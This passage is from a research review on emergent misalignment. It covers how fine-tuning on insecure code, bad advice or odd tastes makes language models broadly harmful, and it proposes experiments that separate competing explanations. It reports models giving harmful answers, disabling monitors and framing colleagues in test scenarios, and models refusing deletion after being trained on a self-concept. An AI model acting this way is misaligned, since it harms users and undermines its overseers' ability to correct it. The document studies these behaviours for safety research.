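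The answers also differed in how much harm they could do. The evil reply about the ankle contains accurate medical information, and its tone would warn off most readers, so a calm, wrong answer could do more damage. Training on wrong advice also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while training on the evil answers hardly changed them. Su and colleagues reasonably conclude that lost knowledge can't explain the evil models' behaviour.

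Perhaps any strongly marked manner spreads easily. Su and colleagues also trained models on a flattering character and on one that confidently makes things up, and these traits showed up across subjects more strongly than evil did. Prompts suited to each character drew harmful instructions from the evil Llama model 76% of the time and from the one that makes things up 72% of the time. For Qwen, the rate was 81% for both. For the original models, it was at most 1%.

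Making up facts doesn't imply a wish to hurt anyone, so the training data didn't need to show malice to make the model obey harmful requests. But obeying harmful requests is different from emergent misalignment, as the original jailbreak control showed.

### Which bad examples matter most

Instead of comparing whole datasets, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, estimated how much each bad example contributes. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on Wang and colleagues' wrong advice about cars, careers and education. They then used influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted for slightly more:

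influence of example m = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓₘ

Here φ measures the model's tendency to give misaligned answers, and ℓₘ is the model's penalty on example m. ∇ denotes the slope of each with respect to the model's weights, and H describes the curvature of the total training penalty. An example has high influence if reducing its penalty also makes misaligned answers more likely.

The researchers checked the estimates by removing a fifth of the examples and training again, 12 times for each condition. They compared influence with a harmfulness score from WildGuard, a model that classifies unsafe messages. For the career advice, the results were roughly as follows:

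| Fifth of the examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Random | 45% |
| Most influential | 40% |
| Least influential | 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | 47% |

The differences were larger when models were trained on small selections of the data. The most influential tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than a random tenth did, and the least influential tenth produced a rate about 20 points lower. WildGuard's score also ranked examples in roughly the right order, but the difference between the top and bottom was usually smaller.

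WildGuard distinguished bad advice from good almost perfectly when the researchers mixed the two, but it was much less useful for identifying which bad advice mattered most. Some property other than harm may help determine that, and intent is an obvious candidate.

Intent is a plausible explanation for why some examples are more influential than others. One of the most influential replies tells a mobile developer to wait for an invitation to join NASA as a lead scientist. Another suggests explaining a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the least influential replies recommends a beginner's course to a software engineer with 14 years' experience. A reader could easily take the first two for mockery and the last for carelessness.

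But harmful and careless examples are also more wrong than merely odd ones. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate examples for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, confidence and the vulnerability of the user, but not for apparent intent. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but selecting examples by any of these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting by influence did. They say they found no convincing explanation of what makes an example influential.

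Part of the difference may come from how well the models learned the narrow task rather than from character. A model trained on the least influential fifth gave bad career advice slightly under 80% of the time, instead of about 95%.

Different models also disagreed about which examples mattered. Rank correlations between pairs of models were mostly between 0.3 and 0.6 for car advice, and some were negative for careers and education. Repeated runs of one model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. If malice were plain in the text and drove the effect, capable models should agree more. A defender of the theory could say that each model perceives intent differently, but would then need a way to measure those perceptions.

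Training loss, the −ln p penalty on each reply, barely predicted which examples mattered. If the loss reflects how surprising the replies were before training, this is evidence against the simple version of the optimisation-pressure account.

### Unpopular tastes

Emergent misalignment is hardest to explain by harmful intent when the training data contain no bad advice. *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* (Woodruff, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on conversations in which the user asks about art, music or architecture and the assistant expresses an unpopular taste, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos or Soviet-era housing blocks. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions 15.9% of the time.

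Popular tastes, expressed in the same contexts and just as forcefully, caused much less misalignment. Longer and milder statements of unpopular taste still caused misalignment, so the effect doesn't depend on the assistant being loud or abrupt. Woodruff also found the effect in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the model "perceives" malign intent in these examples anyway. Their evidence is that training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the misalignment, perhaps by explaining the intent away. But optimisation pressure could also explain this result, as it could with insecure code.

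The simplest alternative is that the model learns nonconformity. Someone who likes what most people dislike may also enjoy saying what most people find offensive. One commenter on Woodruff's note proposed testing this with questions where the unpopular answer is the better one, such as whether to follow your passion when choosing a career. A nonconformist model should question the popular advice, while a malicious model should recommend it if the advice is as bad as the commenter supposed.

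Some evidence suggests that unpopular tastes and misalignment don't both come from a single trait of nonconformity. Inoculation made Tan and colleagues' models much less misaligned, but they still expressed unpopular tastes far more often than the original model. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a similar result from combining inoculation with training on self-reports. This treatment reduced the models' unpopular tastes, but their tastes remained less mainstream than GPT-4.1's. A model can evidently learn the tastes without most of the misalignment, although these models may have learned to be unconventional only about art.

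Woodruff chose the unpopular tastes in this dataset because models that were already misaligned tended to express them. The fine-tuning therefore taught GPT-4.1 to sound like a misaligned model when discussing art, and the persona account can explain why the rest of the character followed without any inference about intent. It is unclear whether unpopular tastes chosen without looking at misaligned models would have the same effect.

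### Inferring intent from misalignment

Tan and colleagues' suggestion may be right, but it shows how easily an intent explanation can become circular. The reasoning is circular if we infer that the model perceived malice in unpopular tastes because they caused misalignment, and none in popular tastes because they didn't. No dataset could then count against the explanation, because we would be identifying perceived intent by its effect, as experimenters do with Skinner's reinforcer. To avoid this, someone has to rate the apparent intent of the examples before seeing what they do to a model.

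The result from another harmless dataset can also be explained in many ways after the fact. In *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* (2025), J. Bostock fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano on 200 correct but scatological answers, such as "Dog poo" for a question about what one might find on a pavement. The model then gave rare but clearly harmful answers, including one about wanting to hack into government systems. Fine-tuning on ordinary answers to the same questions had less effect.

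In the comments, one reader suggested that safe behaviour is fragile because the original training text contains little of it. Another suggested that the model knows so well how assistants normally talk that crude answers must come from an evil version of one. The second noted that these explanations start from opposite premises, and called it "arguably" concerning that both seemed plausible.

The crude answers were also more surprising than the ordinary ones. Their training loss, which is −ln p measured in nats, started at about 6 rather than about 3, making each word or part of a word roughly 20 times less probable. A commenter rewrote the crude answers in mystical language, describing the farmer who spreads manure as "consciousness fertilizing itself". The loss then started even higher, at about 7 nats, but the model became less misaligned.

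A mystical answer is surprising but doesn't suggest malice, so this result favours the persona account and self-perception theory over an explanation based on surprise alone. However, it comes from only one informal run on a very small model.

Small effects like these also depend on how the answers are scored. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, repeated both experiments on Llama-3.1-8B and found misalignment rates of 5.88% for unpopular tastes and 4.52% for scatological answers. With the same cut-off, the rate for unpopular tastes ranged from 3.72% to 8.02% depending on the judge model. Gupta and colleagues say their results don't distinguish a persona from a general weakening of safety training.

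Even ordinary data can appear to cause misalignment. *We Need a Better Way to Evaluate Emergent Misalignment* describes a small Qwen model that scored as misaligned after training on real, benign datasets. When the researchers read the answers themselves, they discounted some that turned into fiction or only gave poor advice, and found only traces of misalignment.

### What each comparison holds constant

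An experiment on intent should keep the harm, the surprise and the wording the same. None of the comparisons so far does all three:

| Comparison | Same harm? | Same surprise? | Same wording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code with and without an educational request | Yes, in the replies | No | Yes, in the replies |
| Evil and ordinary numbers | Yes, none | Not established | Same format, different numbers |
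| Evil character and wrong advice | No | Not established | No |
| Most and least influential advice | No | Not matched, though loss predicts little | No |
| Unpopular and popular tastes | Yes, none | Probably not | Similar style, different tastes |
| Scatological and ordinary answers | Yes, none | No, about 6 and 3 nats | No |
| Scatological and mystical answers | Yes, none | Roughly, about 6 and 7 nats | No |

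Researchers could come closer to isolating apparent intent by writing deliberate-looking and accidental-looking versions of the same bad advice and keeping only the pairs in which both versions are about equally probable under the model before fine-tuning. The wording would still have to differ somewhat, because it determines whether the advice looks deliberate.

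## Whether the model treats the behaviour as its own

Testing two other claims of self-perception theory could distinguish it from the persona account, which even a clean experiment on intent couldn't do. The first is that bad behaviour changes a model more when the behaviour is the model's own. The second is that the model's changed view of itself causes the broader misalignment. Most of the evidence on these claims comes from experiments designed for other purposes.

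### Replies the model wrote itself

Dubiński and colleagues used wrong trivia answers to test the effect of authorship. They gave GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B an inoculation prompt asking for obviously incorrect answers to trivia and truthful answers to everything else. GPT-4.1 called Mars the eleventh planet from the Sun, and Qwen called it the 47th. They then fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4.1 on its own wrong answers (on-policy) and another on Qwen's (off-policy), with the same prompt in both datasets.

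With that prompt, the on-policy copy gave misaligned answers to the standard questions 11.6% of the time, and the off-policy copy did so 21.6% of the time. If authorship mattered in a simple way, the on-policy copy should have had the higher rate, since people should learn more about themselves from their own lies than from someone else's.

But the comparison doesn't isolate authorship, because a model also assigns higher probability to its own replies. Dubiński and colleagues had to discard every answer containing a word that began with "a", or the on-policy copy would have had almost nothing to learn. A defender of Bem could add that the prompt actually caused GPT-4.1's own wrong answers, so it is a better excuse for them than for Qwen's.

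A follow-up experiment could not separate the effects of authorship and surprise, because DeepSeek-V3.1 had itself written much of the least surprising training data. Five models wrote wrong answers, and the researchers ranked the answers to each question by the probability DeepSeek assigned them before training. They then trained DeepSeek on each rank separately, with the prompt that presents wrong answers as a game. Tested with that prompt, the model trained on the least surprising answers, which had an average penalty of 0.53, was misaligned 0.2% of the time. The rate rose to 8.7% at the fourth rank, where the average penalty was 1.60, and was 7.4% at the fifth.

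Training without an excuse is a better test of Bem's theory, because nothing in the conversation then explains the behaviour away. These are the misalignment rates on the plain standard questions:

| Model and training data | Replies by the model itself | Replies by another model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, insecure code (first repeat) | 28.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code (second repeat) | 26.2% | 35.8% |
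| GPT-4.1, bad security advice | 76.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, bad security advice | 46.4% | 51.4% |

Three of the four rows go against the authorship prediction, though the Qwen gap is small. The third row fits the prediction and contradicts the simple version of optimisation pressure, but this may only be because GPT-4.1 writes more sinister advice than Qwen, as the two sets of replies differ in content as well as authorship. The off-policy rate for insecure code changed by 22 points between repeats, so the ten-point gap in the second repeat is hard to interpret.

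It is also debatable whether the on-policy code counts as GPT-4.1's own behaviour. The model apparently wrote the code in response to the educational requests, and the no-excuse dataset then paired it with requests that gave no educational reason. GPT-4.1 had therefore not written insecure code unasked, which is what would suggest malice.

### The same sentences presented as someone else's

In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided differences in content by keeping the sentences the same and changing whose they appeared to be. They had GPT-4o write short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, as someone who held a particular belief about themselves. The six beliefs were that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the opposite of each. The researchers took them from Aaron Beck's cognitive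 model, the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy.

They trained a separate copy of each model on about 343 reactions for each belief. Then they gave it a questionnaire in which every item describes a situation and offers six replies, one for each belief. The main measure was how much more often a model chose the belief it had been trained on, for kinds of question that the training didn't cover. In Llama-3.1-8B, the increase depended on how the training data presented the reactions:

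| How the training data presented the reactions | Increase in choosing the trained belief |
|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 22.0 points |
| The thoughts of someone called Sam | 16.5 points |
| Entries in the model's own thought record | 13.8 points |
| Examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 points |

The order was the same in the other two models they tried. Self-perception theory predicts the first two rows, and surprise is a less likely explanation here because the training penalty fell by similar amounts in all four versions. But the thought record had less effect than Sam's thoughts, even though it also belonged to the model. Wu and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on whether the model produces the reactions as its own replies, not on whether they are in the first person.

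Training also changed the models' answers about other people. The researchers rewrote the questionnaire to ask about Sam, and about Jordan, who never appeared in training. Within each version of the training, answers about the model, Sam and Jordan changed by similar amounts, at most 2.4 points apart. Someone who concludes from their own behaviour that they are incapable has no reason to think the same of Jordan. The models seem to have learned mostly how people in general react, with a small extra effect for whoever's reactions they were trained on.

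### Models that rate themselves as harmful

Vaugrante and colleagues asked whether a model's self-description changes along with its behaviour. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then realigned each model with correct answers or secure code. At each stage they asked the models to rate themselves in four ways. In one, the model chose between two labels. In another, two languages each stood for a trait, and the model had to answer an unrelated question in the language for the trait that applied to it.

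The models rated themselves on a scale from 0 to 1, with 1 the most misaligned. Their average rating was 0.04 before fine-tuning, 0.53 after the harmful training and 0.19 after realignment. Across 15 versions of the models, self-ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79 with how harmful the models' answers were. The training data included no requests for self-ratings.

Self-perception theory predicts that the models will describe themselves as misaligned, but so does the persona account, since a malicious character might well describe itself as malicious. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned to describe themselves this way as one more behaviour, without examining themselves.

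Realignment also reduced the trivia models' self-rated harmfulness from 0.62 to 0.14, but it reduced the harmfulness of their answers only from 0.71 to 0.43. The smallest model trained on code was slightly more harmful after realignment than before. If self-description controlled behaviour, behaviour should have improved more. The comparison is rough, though, because the researchers scored only the most harmful of ten answers to each question.

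*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gives another reason to be careful with self-reports. It found that training models to predict their own behaviour made their predictions more accurate but also changed the behaviour. A Llama model's predictions partly described how it had behaved before the training. On another test, self-reports improved partly because training had made the model's behaviour more typical of models in general, and so easier to predict without knowing anything about that particular model.

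### Harmful models that describe themselves as good

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff and colleagues found that some harmful models don't describe themselves as harmful. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on six kinds of bad data and asked each model whether it more closely resembled a description of a well-behaved AI system or a description of a misaligned one.

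Models trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports advice and bad medical advice chose the misaligned description 96% to 100% of the time. Models trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice chose the well-behaved description every time. But when the researchers took the worst of ten answers to each question, that answer was harmful 65% of the time for the insecure-code model, 97% for the security model and 92% for the legal model. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same division less sharply.

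Models trained on insecure code behave badly but, when asked, identify with the good system. This is awkward for Bem's self-perception theory, which is about how people come to state attitudes that match their behaviour. Insecure code is also the example that people most want the theory to explain.

The results of a second test seem to agree with the first, but they show how the model describes itself rather than whether it recognizes its own writing. Each model was given its own earlier answer and an alternative, and had to choose which it would be more likely to write. The insecure-code model picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless and 14% of the time when it was harmful. However, the alternative was always the opposite kind of answer, so a model that simply preferred the harmless option would produce nearly the same figures.

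A defender of the theory could point out that the three models' self-ratings rose from the original's 0.04 to between 0.28 and 0.41. The models may have had a mildly worse view of themselves that a choice between two extreme descriptions couldn't detect. Weckauff and colleagues also found that the internal directions linked to harmful behaviour and to self-assessment were nearly at right angles in every model, including those that called themselves misaligned. This preliminary analysis suggests that a model's harmful behaviour and its self-assessment can change independently.

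### Correlation, intervention and mediation

A correlation between self-ratings and harmful behaviour shows that the two change together. Researchers can show that a model's self-description affects its behaviour by changing the self-description and observing what the model then does. Self-perception theory also requires mediation, meaning that the bad training data changes the self-description and that this change then produces the misalignment.

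In the simplest linear model,

total effect of training = direct effect + a × b

where a is how much the training changes the self-description, and b is how much misalignment changes per unit of self-description when the training data stay the same. Suppose training on insecure code raises the self-rating by 0.5 and misaligned answers by 20 percentage points. If raising the self-rating by 0.1 adds one point of misalignment, then b is 10 and the self-description accounts for 0.5 × 10 = 5 of the 20 points. The other 15 came about some other way.

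Vaugrante and colleagues' results show that fine-tuning often has a large effect on a model's self-description (a). Weckauff and colleagues' insecure-code model shows that this effect can be zero, at least on the two-description test. The mediated effect (a × b) is then also zero, whatever effect self-description has on behaviour (b). Researchers can estimate b by changing only the self-description. To establish mediation, they need to estimate a and b for the same model, data and measure of self-description, with an intervention that doesn't change the behaviour by another route.

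Weckauff and colleagues happened to run one relevant intervention, in which they trained models to claim consciousness before training them on bad advice. This increased how misaligned the models said they were but hardly changed how often they gave harmful answers, so b was close to zero for that change in self-description.

### Training a model to recognize its own writing

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* reports the most extensive interventions. Tagade and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-32B and ByteDance's open model Seed-OSS-36B to recognize their own writing. Each of the 2,000 training examples contained a news article and two summaries, one by the model and one by Claude, and the model had to identify its own. The researchers measured misalignment by averaging results from the standard questions, a truthfulness test, and two scenarios in which the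 model could disable a monitor or frame a colleague.

They first checked how emergent misalignment affected self-recognition. In all but one case, training on bad data reduced self-recognition to about chance. This result alone makes it harder to argue that a misaligned model tracks which behaviour is its own.

Self-recognition training then reversed the misalignment. In GPT-4.1 models trained on unpopular tastes, it lowered the average misalignment score from 0.49 to nearly the original model's 0.03. Training on correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general-knowledge questions had a similar effect, and all four treatments brought the score to between 0.05 and 0.08. In Qwen, self-recognition training was the least effective of the four. Wang and colleagues had already found that a little benign training can undo emergent misalignment.

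Even training Qwen to count words reversed the misalignment caused by training on unpopular tastes and risky financial advice. It did not reverse the misalignment caused by bad medical advice, which had improved the model's word counting instead of damaging it. Tagade and colleagues suggest that benign training works by restoring abilities that the bad data damaged. That explanation rests on one exception in one model, but it would also account for the reversal from self-recognition training, so the reversal results don't support a special role for the self.

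Self-recognition did better when it came before the bad data. In GPT-4.1 it was the only treatment that improved all four measures. Correct financial or medical advice made Qwen more misaligned when risky financial advice followed, while self-recognition never made a model substantially worse. In Seed, though, correct medical advice protected better against risky financial advice than self-recognition did.

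Self-perception theory can explain this protection in two ways. Self-recognition training may strengthen the model's inner cues, or it may help the model notice that the bad replies aren't its own. But the theory could also have explained the opposite result, since a model better at keeping track of itself might learn more from replies that appear under its name. It is also unclear why a model's recognition of its own news summaries should be a stronger cue to good character than a record of giving correct medical advice.

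### Random labels and the missing name

To test whether a confused identity causes misalignment, Tagade and colleagues used the same summaries but randomly labelled one of each pair as the model's own. Adding this training to the bad data made Qwen and Seed more misaligned than the bad data alone did, whether it came before or after. OpenAI's safety checks rejected the GPT-4.1 versions. The researchers read this as a sign of severe misalignment, though we can't tell from a rejection what the models did.

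More than any other result, this one suggests that disturbing a model's sense of itself worsens emergent misalignment. It fits Bem's restriction, because weaker inner cues should allow more inference from behaviour. But random labels also teach a model that its answers needn't depend on the question. A fairer comparison would include random labels for a task unrelated to identity, such as counting words.

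Tagade and colleagues also trained Qwen on bad data without the line "You are Qwen…", which the model's chat format adds by default. This reduced the resulting misalignment on all three datasets, and by more than half for risky financial advice. Perhaps the model needs a named self for the bad behaviour to attach to. But the result would also fit the persona account, with the behaviour attaching to a named character. And if the test prompts still included the line, the mismatch with training could by itself have reduced the misalignment.

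### Dozens of answers to "Who are you?"

If fine-tuning leads a model to infer a character, we might expect the model to describe that character consistently. Tagade and colleagues asked each misaligned model "Who are you?" 100 times and grouped similar answers. The original models' answers formed one or two groups. For most of the misaligned models, the answers formed many more groups, sometimes dozens, and often failed to name the model's real developer. The researchers conclude that emergent misalignment breaks down the model's good character rather than giving it a coherent bad one.

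This counts against the simplest version of self-perception theory, in which a model examines its behaviour and draws a conclusion about itself. It also counts against a persona account with a single villain, but not one with a distribution over many characters. However, the question is mainly about the model's name, and a model could be unsure whether it is GPT-4.1 and still act like someone who enjoys causing harm.

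GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code was an exception, because it still identified itself correctly. Its answers about its identity became scattered only when the researchers asked for them as a Python string, which is another case of misalignment that depends on the prompt. Interventions on self-modelling also worked less well on this model. If a disturbed self-description caused the misalignment, training on insecure code should have disturbed the model's self-description on ordinary questions too, since the misalignment appears there.

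### Self-descriptions as training data

*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trained models directly on descriptions of what they are, without showing them any preferences or actions. A version taught that it was its parameters and would end when they were deleted refused deletion 45 percentage points more often than the original model. Across five such self-conceptions and five models, 72 of 75 comparisons went in the predicted direction. The models didn't become more protective in general, and were often more willing to approve changes to things they had not learned to identify with.

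So b can be well above zero when the behaviour is closely related to the self-description. Refusing deletion follows naturally from believing that deletion would end you, but giving dangerous medical advice follows less directly from anything in that training.

Tagade and colleagues ran an experiment more closely related to misalignment. They took GPT-4.1 models trained on unpopular tastes, asked them questions about themselves, and fine-tuned the original GPT-4.1 on their answers. The resulting model was slightly more misaligned than the models that wrote the answers, mainly in the scenarios about monitors and colleagues. Fine-tuning on the original model's answers had no similar effect.

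A model's text can pass on traits that its content doesn't mention, as the lists of numbers from the owl-loving model did. Tagade and colleagues suspect that the self-descriptions passed on misalignment in the same way. If unrelated text from the same misaligned models had as much effect, the content of the self-descriptions would not explain the misalignment.

The researchers also mixed self-reports into the unpopular-taste data. This is close to preventing the model from forming a bad view of itself. It reduced misalignment more than the same share of ordinary helpful chat did, and more than an inoculation prompt. At the largest share tested, the self-reports increased the number of training examples by 50%. The advantage over ordinary chat is the best support here for the claim that self-description matters, although it comes from one model and one kind of data. It doesn't establish that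 the model's view of itself mediates the effect, because the self-reports may have strengthened the usual Assistant character in some other way.

### From reactions to beliefs to behaviour

Wu and colleagues' study tests more of the causal chain than the others. Training on reactions made all ten models choose the trained belief more often, by 14 to 24 percentage points, on kinds of question the training had not covered. It also changed behaviour that the data never showed. Models trained on the reactions of someone who felt incapable chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as models trained on the opposite belief, on factual questions that both could answer correctly. Before running this task, the researchers had predicted that beliefs about competence would affect it most.

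They then found the direction in which each belief had shifted a model's internal activity, using only questionnaire items of the kind covered by the training. Adding this direction to an untrained model's internal activity also shifted its answers on the other items. At the most effective settings, this shift was 30% to 60% as large as the one training produced, depending on the model. Removing the part of the weight change specific to one belief weakened that belief. In Llama-3.1-8B, the trained belief's share of choices among beliefs of the same tone, positive or negative, fell from 51.1% to 44.8%, about a third of the way to chance. Removing the part specific to another belief lowered it only to 49.9%.

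These results are good evidence that the models acquired something that works like a belief. Stating the belief in a prompt instead of training it also reproduced the behavioural effects in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. But the removal experiment measured only answers to the questionnaire. To show that training changed behaviour through the belief, the researchers would have to remove the belief and check whether the extra "I don't know" answers disappeared.

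The effect also differs from emergent misalignment. The belief-trained models gave misaligned answers at most 0.1% of the time, compared with 8.9% to 17.4% for models trained on harmful advice. Their training sentences were reactions written to express a belief, so a model had much less to infer from them than from a file-copying function with the wrong permissions.

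## Experiments that could separate the accounts

None of the experiments described so far changes one factor while keeping both the training replies and how surprising they are the same. The experiments proposed in this section are designed to do this, and a few recent studies have already run parts of them.

### One reply in sixteen conversations

In the proposed experiment, researchers would fine-tune every model on the same insecure replies, all similar to the original dataset's file-copying function with open permissions, and change only the conversation around them. Training would act only on the reply, so no model would learn to produce the surrounding text. Four factors with two versions each give 16 conditions:

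| Factor | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | The user says to set whatever file permissions seem best | The user says to use any of three settings that let everyone edit the file |
| Excuse | The user gives no reason | The user needs a flawed example for a class, and any common flaw will do |
| Visible intent | The user passes on a security scanner's warning about open file permissions | The user passes on a warning about something unrelated |
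| Author | A note says that this model wrote the reply earlier | A note says that a different model wrote the reply while acting as the Assistant |

Using identical code matters because, as Paulo and colleagues found, equally bad examples can differ a lot in how much misalignment they cause. It also means that the wording of the reply can't reveal intent, so the evidence of intent has to come from the scanner's warning. An assistant that opens a file to everyone just after reading that this is dangerous appears to be acting deliberately.

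Researchers should also test models on more than the standard eight questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that fine-tuned models with the same score on those questions can misbehave in different ways. It counts a change as emergent misalignment only if both the question and the content of the answer are outside the training domain, and the change isn't just a loss of ability.

This definition matters especially when the excuse is strong. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on replies that were entirely appropriate in context, such as advice on selecting farm animals by sex. The rate of misaligned answers about gender equality among people then rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. On the standard eight questions, misalignment was at most 2.0% after training on any of their datasets. A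 complete excuse may therefore prevent a broad change of character while the model still copies the behaviour into situations that look similar. A test that did not separate these two effects could make it look as though discounting had failed.

Every model would be tested both with and without cues from its training, because training with excuses can leave a model misaligned only when those cues are present. Based on seven setups, *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* warns that researchers can misread such experiments if they don't control for how different the test prompts are from the training prompts. One way to measure that difference is to compare the model's internal states on the two sets of prompts.

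### Making the replies equally surprising

The optimisation-pressure account can explain many of the existing results by how improbable the reply was before fine-tuning, so the researchers would need to keep that probability equal across conversations. They would calculate the reply's loss in each conversation, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the reply before fine-tuning, and reword the conversations until the losses matched.

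The researchers would have to match the penalty on the decisive tokens separately, because matching the average isn't enough. Suppose a reply has 200 tokens and only one determines whether the file is open to everyone. If an instruction raises that token's probability from 0.01 to 0.5, its penalty falls by 3.9, but the average over the reply falls by only 0.02.

A request that leaves many answers open can excuse a reply without making it more probable. In the earlier two-author calculation, unrequested insecure code had a penalty of 4.2 and raised the chance of malice from 0.01 to 0.34. If a teacher instead asks for any common flaw, and there are 67 equally good ones, both kinds of author choose this particular flaw with a probability of about 0.0149, so the penalty is still 4.2 but the chance of malice stays at 0.01.

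The same method works for choice. If the untrained model picks a particular open setting 30% of the time when free to choose, telling it to use any one of three open settings gives each a similar probability, about 32%, assuming the model obeys 95% of the time.

This doesn't address Wichers and colleagues' version of the account, which depends on how strongly the prompt elicits the trait, not on the exact text. The teacher's request makes insecure code in general very likely, so their version still predicts less misalignment. Matching elicitation too would be difficult, because a request excuses insecure code precisely when a benign author would also supply it. An effect of the excuse would therefore count only against the simple version, in which the model learns more from surprising text.

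### What each account predicts

The table covers experiments in which the researchers have matched the replies on how surprising they are. Most entries are inferences from the accounts, and a dash means the account makes no prediction.

| Change in training | Self-perception | Dissonance | Persona | Easier solution | Optimisation pressure (simple version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant is free to choose | More misalignment | More | More | — | No difference |
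| The user gives an innocent reason | Less | Less | Less | Less, if obeying the user is the easier solution | No difference |
| The user passes on a relevant warning | More | More | More | — | No difference |
| The code appears under another character's name | Less | Less | Less | — | — |
| A different model wrote the Assistant's reply | Less | Less | No difference | — | No difference |
| The innocent reason, for the model's own replies compared with another's | Larger reduction | Larger reduction | Same reduction | — | No difference |
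| The model's self-description can't change | Much less | — | Little difference | — | No difference |

When surprise is matched, varying choice, excuse and visible intent can separate the inference-based accounts from simple surprise, but not self-perception theory from the persona account. Putting the code under another character's name doesn't separate those two either, because the code then gives less evidence about both the Assistant and the model. The experiments in the last three rows do separate them.

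No row clearly separates self-perception from dissonance. Even the value-writing exercise that Matyas and colleagues used may not do so. They expected it to reduce attitude change only under Aronson's version of dissonance theory, but a defender of Bem could say that writing about one's values strengthens one's inner cues, which should also reduce the change. Greenwald raised the same kind of problem about earlier tests of the two theories.

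The easier-solution account has many blanks because it is about which solutions are easy to learn, not how a reader would interpret the replies. Its supporters could fill these in by training a deliberately narrow solution in each condition and measuring how much worse it fits than the general solution. They would then predict more misalignment where the gap is larger.

Testing the prediction about authorship could change opinions much more than the original finding did. Suppose a defender of self-perception theory thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the model's own replies will cause at least 5 points more misalignment, and a supporter of the persona account puts it at 0.1. If the difference appears, the likelihood ratio is 8, and someone who started at even odds should raise their probability for self-perception theory to 0.89. If it doesn't appear, they should lower it to 0.18. These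 numbers are invented, but both sides could agree on real ones before training.

### Swapping authors between two models

A note about who wrote the reply keeps the text identical, but the note may be false, and the model may ignore it. A second experiment would therefore vary the real author. Two models of similar ability, A and B, would answer the same requests and be free to choose the file permissions. If each picks an open setting 30% of the time, about 20,000 answers per model would yield 6,000 insecure replies per model that nobody had asked to be insecure.

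The researchers would then train copies of A on A's replies and on B's, and do the same with copies of B. Each set of replies would be one model's own work and another's in turn. The effect of authorship is

½ × [(A on A's text − A on B's text) + (B on B's text − B on A's text)]

If B writes nastier code than A, one difference rises and the other falls by the same amount, provided the nastier code affects both models equally. This design improves on existing comparisons of on-policy and off-policy data, in which the two sets of replies also differed in content.

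Matching replies for surprise could remove the cue on which the theory depends, because a model may recognize its own writing mainly by the probability it assigns to the text. Before training, the researchers should therefore check that the model can still pick out its own replies from the matched set more often than chance.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, came closest to running the authorship contrast, but they put the text in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on it. They gave models eight pieces of harmful advice about money or sport and then asked 64 broader questions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time when the advice appeared as excerpts from documents, and about 30 percentage points more often when the same advice appeared as examples of how the assistant answers.

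They then presented the advice either as the assistant's own earlier replies or as output from a software tool. Without further instructions, neither presentation caused much misalignment (0% to 4.8%). When the user asked the model to continue the pattern, Gemini continued it about equally often in both cases. Grok 4.1 became misaligned 35.2% of the time after financial advice that appeared to be its own, but less than 2% of the time after the same advice from a tool.

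These results are some evidence against self-perception theory, because appearing to have given the advice had little effect by itself. Grok's result fits the theory better, but Grok may simply tend not to follow instructions to imitate a tool. Several other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, showed no gap between examples and documents. None of the models had actually written the advice, and a prompt doesn't change the weights, so the fine-tuning version is still worth running.

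That version should keep the chat format fixed. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning on human-written web pages about villains and domination didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, whereas fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on the same pages did. The two datasets differed in both authorship and format, so either difference could explain the result.

### Ratings registered before training

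In Bem's interpersonal simulation, outside observers guessed a participant's attitude. The equivalent for a language model is to ask a copy that has not been trained on the data about the person who wrote it. For each condition, the copy would read a sample of the conversations and estimate, from 0 to 100, how likely the writer is to harm users on purpose. It would also rate other explanations, such as carelessness or following orders. Before training any models, the researchers would publish these ratings and use them to predict how the conditions will rank on misalignment.

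If the copy's ratings rank four conditions, random results would match that ranking only 1 time in 24. A mismatch would have to count against the theory, which Bem did not allow for his own simulations. Greenwald hoped his paper would prompt defenders of the theories to state "sufficiently unequivocal operational definitions", and registering the ratings in advance would be one way to do that.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *Alignment Forecasting* that reading the data can predict misalignment. They assembled over 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would clearly increase a particular kind of misbehaviour. In their best method, one AI agent inspects the data, a second model scores how coherent and deliberate the data's push towards misbehaviour is, and a simple statistical model combines that score with other information, such as how common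 the misbehaviour usually is. Given one case where misbehaviour increased and one where it didn't, the method ranks the first as more likely to increase 80% of the time.
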